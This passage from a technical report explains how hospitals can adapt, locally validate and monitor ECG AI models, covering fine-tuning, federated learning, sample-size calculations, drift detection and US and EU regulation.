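If the hospital that will use the model can label some of its own ECGs, it can train the model further on them. Li and colleagues describe two methods, both of which replace the model's final layer with a new one for the local task. Linear probing trains only that layer, while full fine-tuning trains the whole model. After each pass through the training data, they measured the AUROC on separate validation patients, keeping the version that scored highest.

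The choice between linear probing and full fine-tuning depends mostly on the number of local cases. With 256 features, linear probing learns 257 numbers for each label, but it works well only if the existing features already contain what the task needs. Full fine-tuning adjusts all of ECGFounder's weights, which Coppola and colleagues count as 33.8 million, so with 50 cases of a disease it could easily memorise the patients.

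The CAPE study suggests that pooled features often carry over between hospitals even when the classifier doesn't. The features failed in Brazil with a classifier trained in Boston, but they worked well when Khattak and colleagues trained a classifier on 10,000 local ECGs. The average AUROC across five cohorts, including Brazil, was 0.955. The features still contained the information about sex, so only the classifier had to be local. Sex is in every patient's record, though, and a hospital may need years to collect 10,000 ECGs with a confirmed diagnosis.

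Li and colleagues report that fine-tuned ECGFounder beat the comparison models by 0.03 to 0.05 in AUROC on tasks such as estimating ejection fraction and detecting kidney disease. Most of these tests used ECGs from Beth Israel Deaconess in Boston, and some of the pretraining data also came from Boston, so the results are weak evidence of how the model would perform at a distant hospital. After fine-tuning, a model's earlier results at other hospitals no longer apply, and it needs a new test on local patients whose data were not used for fine-tuning.

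### Train across hospitals without sharing ECGs

Privacy rules often stop hospitals from pooling their recordings. In federated learning, each hospital trains on its own ECGs and shares only the model:

1. A central server sends the current model to every hospital.
2. Each hospital trains its copy on its own data for a while and sends back the weights.
3. The server averages the weights, usually in proportion to each hospital's number of ECGs, and starts again.

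If each hospital took a single training step on all its data before each round of model averaging, the result would match pooled training. Hospitals usually take many steps to reduce communication, and their copies of the model drift apart when their patients or labels differ. *FedCVD* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2024) provides a test set for this problem, built from the Shandong, PTB-XL, Shaoxing and Georgia data. Its Shaoxing and Georgia files have no ECGs labelled with premature atrial contractions, so training on them would teach the model that this finding never occurs. Gupta and colleagues count 99 such ECGs in the Georgia data, so the gap there probably comes from how the label was mapped. Federated learning therefore needs harmonised labels as much as pooling does, and they are harder to check when nobody can see all the data.

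Federated learning has had mixed results. In *Application of federated learning techniques for arrhythmia classification using 12-lead ECG signals* (2022), Jimenez Gutierrez, Hassan and colleagues balanced the diagnoses within each of six sources and trained on ECGs from 43,059 patients. Federated training performed comparably to training on the pooled data. In *Feasibility Analysis of Federated Neural Networks for Explainable Detection of Atrial Fibrillation* (2024), it closed only about half of the performance gap between training at one site and training on the pooled data, and the model overfitted to the local data.

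Both studies measure how close federated training comes to pooling the data, so even a perfect result would not solve the problem of new hospitals. *Federated Learning for Cardiovascular Disease Prediction*, a review, notes that one shared model often generalises poorly across participants. Researchers have therefore developed personalised versions that adapt the model to each participant, but these don't help a hospital outside the group. Sharing weights can also leak information about patients, according to *Deep Learning Applied to 12-Lead ECGs*. A systematic review by Li, Xiang and colleagues (2026), *Federated learning for cardiovascular disease prediction*, found that both the evidence in cardiology and testing to the standard needed for clinical use remain uneven.

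### Add hospitals one after another

Continual learning updates a model as each new hospital joins, without retraining on all the old data. The main danger is forgetting, because weights that suit the new hospital may no longer suit the earlier ones. Elastic weight consolidation limits this with a penalty:

loss = loss at the new hospital + (λ / 2) × Σ Fᵢ (wᵢ − wᵢ*)²

Here wᵢ* is a weight's value before the update, and Fᵢ estimates how much the model's earlier performance depended on it. The network can change unimportant weights freely, but the method heavily penalizes changes to important ones. It assumes that one set of weights can work for all the hospitals. If two hospitals label the same trace differently, no such set exists, and the penalty only affects which hospital gets worse results.

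There is little evidence from ECGs. Jimenez Gutierrez and colleagues cite a study that reached an F1 of 0.7, but it combined the penalty with federated training and some sharing of ECGs between hospitals, so the score doesn't show how much the penalty contributed. *Multi-Modal FHIR Sensor Fusion for Real-Time Clinical Decision Support* reports that few of the AI medical devices cleared so far learn continuously, and proposes recalibrating a fixed model at each site as a lighter alternative.

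## Decide whether a model may be used at a given hospital, and keep checking it

A model that does well at hospitals left out of its training may still be unsuitable for a particular one, so each hospital has to decide whether to use it. *Augmentation or erosion?* (2026) reports that hundreds of US hospitals used the Epic Sepsis Model, which predicts a dangerous reaction to infection from health records, before anyone had tested it independently. Its AUROC on 38,455 hospital stays was 0.63. It missed two-thirds of the sepsis cases, and about 88% of its alerts were false. Doctors were unlikely to notice how poorly it performed, because they see alerts one patient at a time.

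### State the use and the harm of each error

A hospital could use a model that detects low ejection fraction to choose extra patients for an ultrasound scan. A false alarm would then lead to one unnecessary scan, and a patient whom the model misses would be no worse off than before. If doctors instead used the model to cancel scans for patients with low scores, a missed case would mean delayed treatment. Cancelling scans therefore requires much higher sensitivity than adding them.

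A regulator clears a model only for a stated use. Viz HCM, for example, looks for signs of hypertrophic cardiomyopathy, a disease that thickens the heart muscle. According to Innolitics' *21 CFR 870.2380*, it is meant to be used in adults without pacemakers, alongside standard care, and not to rule the disease out. A hospital that cancelled scans because of a low score would be using it outside its clearance.

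### Set the limits before the test

A hospital that sets its limits after seeing the results can easily talk itself into accepting them. For a model that selects extra patients for scans, it might write down these limits in advance:

| Measure | Limit |
|---|---|
| Sensitivity | Lower end of the 95% confidence interval above 0.80 |
| False alarms | At most four for each case found (a PPV of at least 0.20) |
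| Rejected ECGs | At most 5% |
| Patients over 75 | Sensitivity at most 0.10 below that of younger patients |

The numbers are hypothetical and should depend on how many scans the hospital can do and how much harm a missed case causes. The limit on rejected ECGs matters because an average can hide a problem at one hospital. For example, the commercial low-ejection-fraction software would have exceeded this limit at Montefiore, where it rejected 32% of the records.

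Every extra limit makes a good model more likely to fail by chance. A model with a 90% chance of meeting each of four independent limits has only a 66% chance of meeting them all. A short list of limits that would change the decision is better than a long one.

### How many ECGs a local test takes

To estimate a sensitivity, Se, to within a margin d with 95% confidence, a hospital needs about this many patients with the condition:

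n = 1.96² × Se × (1 − Se) / d²

For a sensitivity near 0.90 and a margin of 0.05, n is 3.84 × 0.09 / 0.0025, or about 138 cases. The number of ECGs needed to find that many cases depends on prevalence. The last column assumes that the hospital can test 5,000 patients a year, with one ECG each.

| Condition and data | Prevalence | ECGs needed | Time needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right bundle branch block, CPSC | 30.4% | 455 | 1 month |
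| Low ejection fraction, four US institutions | 7.9% | 1,750 | 4 months |
| Right bundle branch block, Shandong | 3.05% | 4,530 | 11 months |
| Low ejection fraction, two Russian cities | 0.6% | 23,000 | 4.6 years |

For low ejection fraction, every one of those patients would also need an ultrasound scan.

The 138 cases are also about enough for the sensitivity limit of 0.80. The model has to find at least 120 of them to meet that limit, and a model with a true sensitivity of 0.90 would do so about 91% of the time. If the limit were 0.85, a similar chance of meeting it would require about 470 cases, or 15,400 ECGs at Shandong's prevalence.

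With only 30 cases, the model would have to find 29 to meet the 0.80 limit, and a model with a true sensitivity of 0.90 would do that only 18% of the time. A small hospital that applied the limit strictly would therefore reject most good models. It could add older cases from its archive, but those are the cases its doctors recognised, so the measured sensitivity would probably be too high. Pooling patients with neighbouring hospitals that use the same machines and labelling rules is usually better.

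The false-alarm rate is much quicker to measure, since 138 patients without the condition are enough to estimate a specificity of 0.90 to within 0.05. Even a small hospital can find out within weeks that a model would produce too many false alarms for its clinic to handle.

When a model reports many findings, the hospital needs to decide on each one separately. It might approve the model for atrial fibrillation but switch off its output for a rare diagnosis with only five local cases.

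### Compare with current practice, then decide

A model with obvious weaknesses may still be better than what a hospital uses now. Lobodzinski and Piotrowicz cite a 2025 study that found errors in 39% of ECGs interpreted by conventional software. A hospital should compare the model with its current method on the same patients, using a reference that doesn't depend on either, such as an ultrasound scan.

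Suppose that, of 138 cases, the model finds 120 and the current method finds 110, with 95 found by both. The model alone finds 25, and the current method alone finds 15. The model's sensitivity is higher by 0.07, but the 95% confidence interval runs from −0.02 to 0.16, so the hospital can't be sure that replacing the current method would help. Using both would find 135 cases, or 98%, but would also cause more false alarms.

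A hospital can collect these results in "silent mode", in which the software scores every new ECG but doctors don't see the scores. Silent mode also shows whether recordings reach the software intact, but not how doctors will respond to the alerts.

If the model meets every limit and improves on current practice, the hospital can approve it. If it fails only for an identifiable group, such as patients recorded on one type of machine, the hospital can approve it only for everyone else, provided the software can recognise that group. If the hospital resets the cut-off using local data, it needs to check the new cut-off on new patients before approval. If the model ranks local patients poorly, the hospital should refuse it.

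### Prove the model general, or test it at each hospital?

Researchers disagree about which evidence should count most. In *External validation of AI models in health should be replaced*, Youssef, Pencina and colleagues (2023) argue for testing models at each hospital before use and repeatedly afterwards. They say researchers often choose external datasets because they are available, not because they resemble the patients the model will affect. Doctors in different places also act differently on the same output, which no outside dataset can capture. Youssef and colleagues doubt that a single model, such as one predicting readmission, could work equally well in Palo Alto, Durham and Mumbai.

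Van Calster, Steyerberg and colleagues (2023) argue in *There is no such thing as a validated prediction model* that patients and measurements differ between places and change over time, so a good result at one external site doesn't show how well a model will do at the next. In a chest X-ray study cited by *Key challenges for delivering clinical impact with artificial intelligence* (2019), specificity at one fixed cut-off ranged from 0.566 to 1.000 across five datasets.

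The best argument for external tests is that tests at one hospital can't expose a shortcut that works only there. If a network predicts pneumonia by recognising the scanner used on the wards, where pneumonia is more common, it will pass every test at that hospital until the scanner changes. *TRIAGE* (2026) argues that results from several centres, reported separately, are stronger evidence that a model detects disease rather than quirks of a dataset. Retuning a model at each hospital creates separate versions, each with less evidence behind it.

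Youssef and colleagues could reply that repeated testing would catch the failure once the scanner changed, but some patients would already have received wrong results, and hospitals with few cases would take a long time to notice. Their argument is also strongest for models whose inputs reflect how a hospital works, such as which tests doctors order. An ECG trace depends less on such habits, although filters, referral and labelling still differ between hospitals.

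*Bridging the Artificial Intelligence Translation Gap in Perioperative Pulmonary and Respiratory Complications* (2026) proposes that the evidence required for a model should depend on where it is claimed to work. Local and silent testing may be enough for a model that one hospital builds for itself, while a model meant for many hospitals needs external tests. A hospital buying an ECG model should want both kinds of testing, because external results also make a small local test more informative.

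For example, suppose the model's sensitivity at other hospitals averages 0.88, with a standard deviation of 0.05 between hospitals. The local test finds 23 of 30 cases, a sensitivity of 0.77 with a standard error of 0.077. Weighting each figure by one over its squared uncertainty gives

(400 × 0.88 + 168 × 0.77) / 568 = 0.85

The 95% interval is about 0.76 to 0.93, compared with 0.59 to 0.88 from the local test alone. This assumes the hospital resembles the others. If its machines or patients are unusual, the local result should count for more.

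### Monitoring without labels

Once doctors start using a model, they scan more of the patients it flags. A fair check of its accuracy therefore requires scanning a random sample of the other patients too, which is slow and expensive. Between these checks, a hospital can track measures that don't require a diagnosis: patients' age and sex, the share of ECGs flagged, the spread of the model's scores, the share of recordings rejected, and the ECG machines in use.

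The alert rate is the easiest to track, but for a rare condition it reveals extra false alarms much better than missed cases. If a model has a sensitivity and specificity of 0.90 and the prevalence is 3.05%, it flags 12.4% of ECGs. A hospital with 700 ECGs a week should expect 87 alerts, and chance alone would keep the number between about 61 and 113 in nearly every week. If specificity dropped to 0.85, the average would rise to 121, which the hospital would soon notice. If sensitivity dropped from 0.90 to 0.60, the average would only fall to 81, and it would take about 11,700 ECGs, or 17 weeks, for a drop that small to reach the edge of the range expected from chance.

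More elaborate methods compare all the scores, or the recordings themselves, with those of an earlier reference group. One common measure is the maximum mean discrepancy:

MMD² = average k(x, x′) + average k(y, y′) − 2 × average k(x, y)

Here x and x′ are two reference patients, y and y′ are two recent ones, and k is high when two patients' values are similar. If nothing has changed, patients are as similar across the groups as within them, and the result is close to zero. A statistical test then estimates whether a larger value could be due to chance.

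Kore, Abbasi Bavil and colleagues (2024), in *Empirical data drift detection experiments on real-world medical imaging data*, tested drift detection on 239,235 chest X-rays from an Ontario hospital system. When COVID-19 arrived, the model's average AUROC barely moved, but a test on the images and the model's outputs detected the change in the data after a delay. The test was much less sensitive to gradual changes in the patients. With 500 images, it never detected an increase in the share of men, and with 4,000 it did so only once the increase reached 40%.

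Counting men and women would have been a better way to detect a change in the sex ratio. A rise from 50% to 55% men between two groups of 4,000 patients is more than four times its standard error. Hospitals should track age and sex directly and keep the complex tests for changes nobody thought to track.

An alarm shows that something has changed, which doesn't necessarily mean the model has become worse. A sudden jump on one date suggests new equipment or software, and a slow change suggests different patients. Either way, the next step is to label a fresh sample of ECGs.

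Many hospitals do less than this. *Generative AI adoption is more widespread than predictive AI at US hospitals* (2026) found that 66% of US hospitals used predictive AI in 2025, most often from the supplier of their records system. *Adoption of Machine Learning in US Hospital Electronic Health Record Systems* reported that 70.7% of hospitals using machine learning in 2024 checked the accuracy of most or all of their models, and 58.1% monitored models after introducing them. The title of an interview study, *Managing a "responsibility vacuum" in AI monitoring and governance in healthcare* (2025), suggests one reason, which is that no one is clearly responsible for monitoring. A hospital should name the person who receives the alarms and can switch the model off.

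### Seven hospitals in Toronto

In *Detecting and Remediating Harmful Data Shifts*, Subasri, Krishnan and colleagues (2025) trained a network to predict death within two weeks from 91 items in health records, such as laboratory results. The records covered 143,049 patients at five academic and two community hospitals. The study did not use ECGs, so its results are only indirect evidence about ECG models.

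Models trained at the academic hospitals transferred to the community ones, but not the reverse. When a community model was tested at the academic hospitals, its AUROC fell by 0.05 in patients aged 65 or over. In younger patients, its AUROC rose by 0.07 but its AUPRC fell by 0.26, which could happen if a smaller share of younger patients died at the academic hospitals than at the community ones.

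The type of hospital may not be the reason. The academic group had more than twice as many admissions, came from more hospitals, and was in the city centre, while the community hospitals were in the suburbs. An earlier version of the study, *Diagnosing and remediating harmful data shifts* (2023), reports that 30–31% of the patients who died at the community hospitals had come from nursing homes, compared with 8–22% at the academic ones.

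Training on all seven hospitals raised the AUROC by 0.04 for both types of hospital, and training on community hospitals alone raised it by 0.05 for the community ones. The 0.01 difference is too small to matter, given standard deviations of 0.03 to 0.04. In the 2023 version, training on all seven made results worse at the community hospitals, so the best mix of training data remains uncertain.

The laboratory changes suggest monitoring how tests are ordered as well as which equipment is used. Switching to a more sensitive troponin test, which detects heart damage, caused no detectable shift. Changes in how many BNP and D-dimer tests one hospital ordered did cause shifts, and the AUROC for patients with respiratory disease fell by 0.12. For an ECG model, the equivalent would be a new rule about who gets an ECG, which a log of machines and software wouldn't record.

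Subasri and colleagues also updated the model whenever their test detected a shift, and report that during the pandemic this gave an AUROC 0.44 higher than leaving the model unchanged. This is hard to believe. AUROC can't exceed 1, so the unchanged model would have scored 0.56 at most, yet the original model had scored between 0.75 and 0.87 in the diagnostic groups they describe. Updating may help, but this figure isn't reliable evidence of how much.

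### Reporting guidelines and regulations

Reporting guidelines set out what researchers should disclose, not how well a model must perform. TRIPOD+AI covers prediction models and STARD-AI covers studies of diagnostic accuracy. *TRIAGE* summarises their shared principles as clear reporting of where the data came from, how the researchers validated the model and the conditions under which the accuracy figures apply. TRIPOD+AI also includes items on the number and location of the centres and on results in key subgroups. A hospital can use these items as questions for a supplier.

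In the United States, the main document on AI-enabled devices is still a non-binding draft, which the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) issued in January 2025. Taylor (2026), in *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year*, reports that finalising it is a top priority for the agency in the 2027 fiscal year. According to Mondaq's *AI may make your device more efficient*, the draft recommends validating a device on data from sites that didn't supply training data, and reporting results by sex, age, race, ethnicity, disease, clinical site and recording equipment. MedTech Dive reported that the draft also recommends that manufacturers explain how the results generalise across clinical sites and plan to monitor performance after sale.

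Retuning a model locally may count as a change to the device. Separate FDA guidance, *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (final, current version August 2025), explains how manufacturers can get planned updates authorised in advance. Before altering a model, a hospital should ask whether its supplier's plan covers local changes.

Both documents address manufacturers and FDA staff, so neither requires a hospital to test a device on its own patients. The rules for models that hospitals build themselves are less settled. RAPS's *Experts favor a new regulatory framework for clinical AI models* (2026) reports that Scott Gottlieb, a former head of the FDA, proposed that Congress write separate rules for models that academic medical centres develop and use.

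The EU's AI Act, as passed in 2024, goes further by requiring data for high-risk systems to reflect the geographical and functional setting of the intended use, as far as that use makes necessary. Instructions must include performance for specific groups where appropriate, and organisations using a system must monitor it according to those instructions. The Act doesn't set a minimum accuracy or prescribe a local test like the one above.

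These duties don't yet apply to AI in medical devices. An amendment that took effect on 27 July 2026 postponed them to 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products, according to the European Parliament. The earlier deadline was August 2027, according to FEDIL, Luxembourg's industry federation, which lists medical devices among those products. The amendment also extends the legal basis for processing some personal data to detect bias, according to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026), which could make tests by ethnicity easier to run. Until 2028, the EU's existing medical device rules continue to apply.
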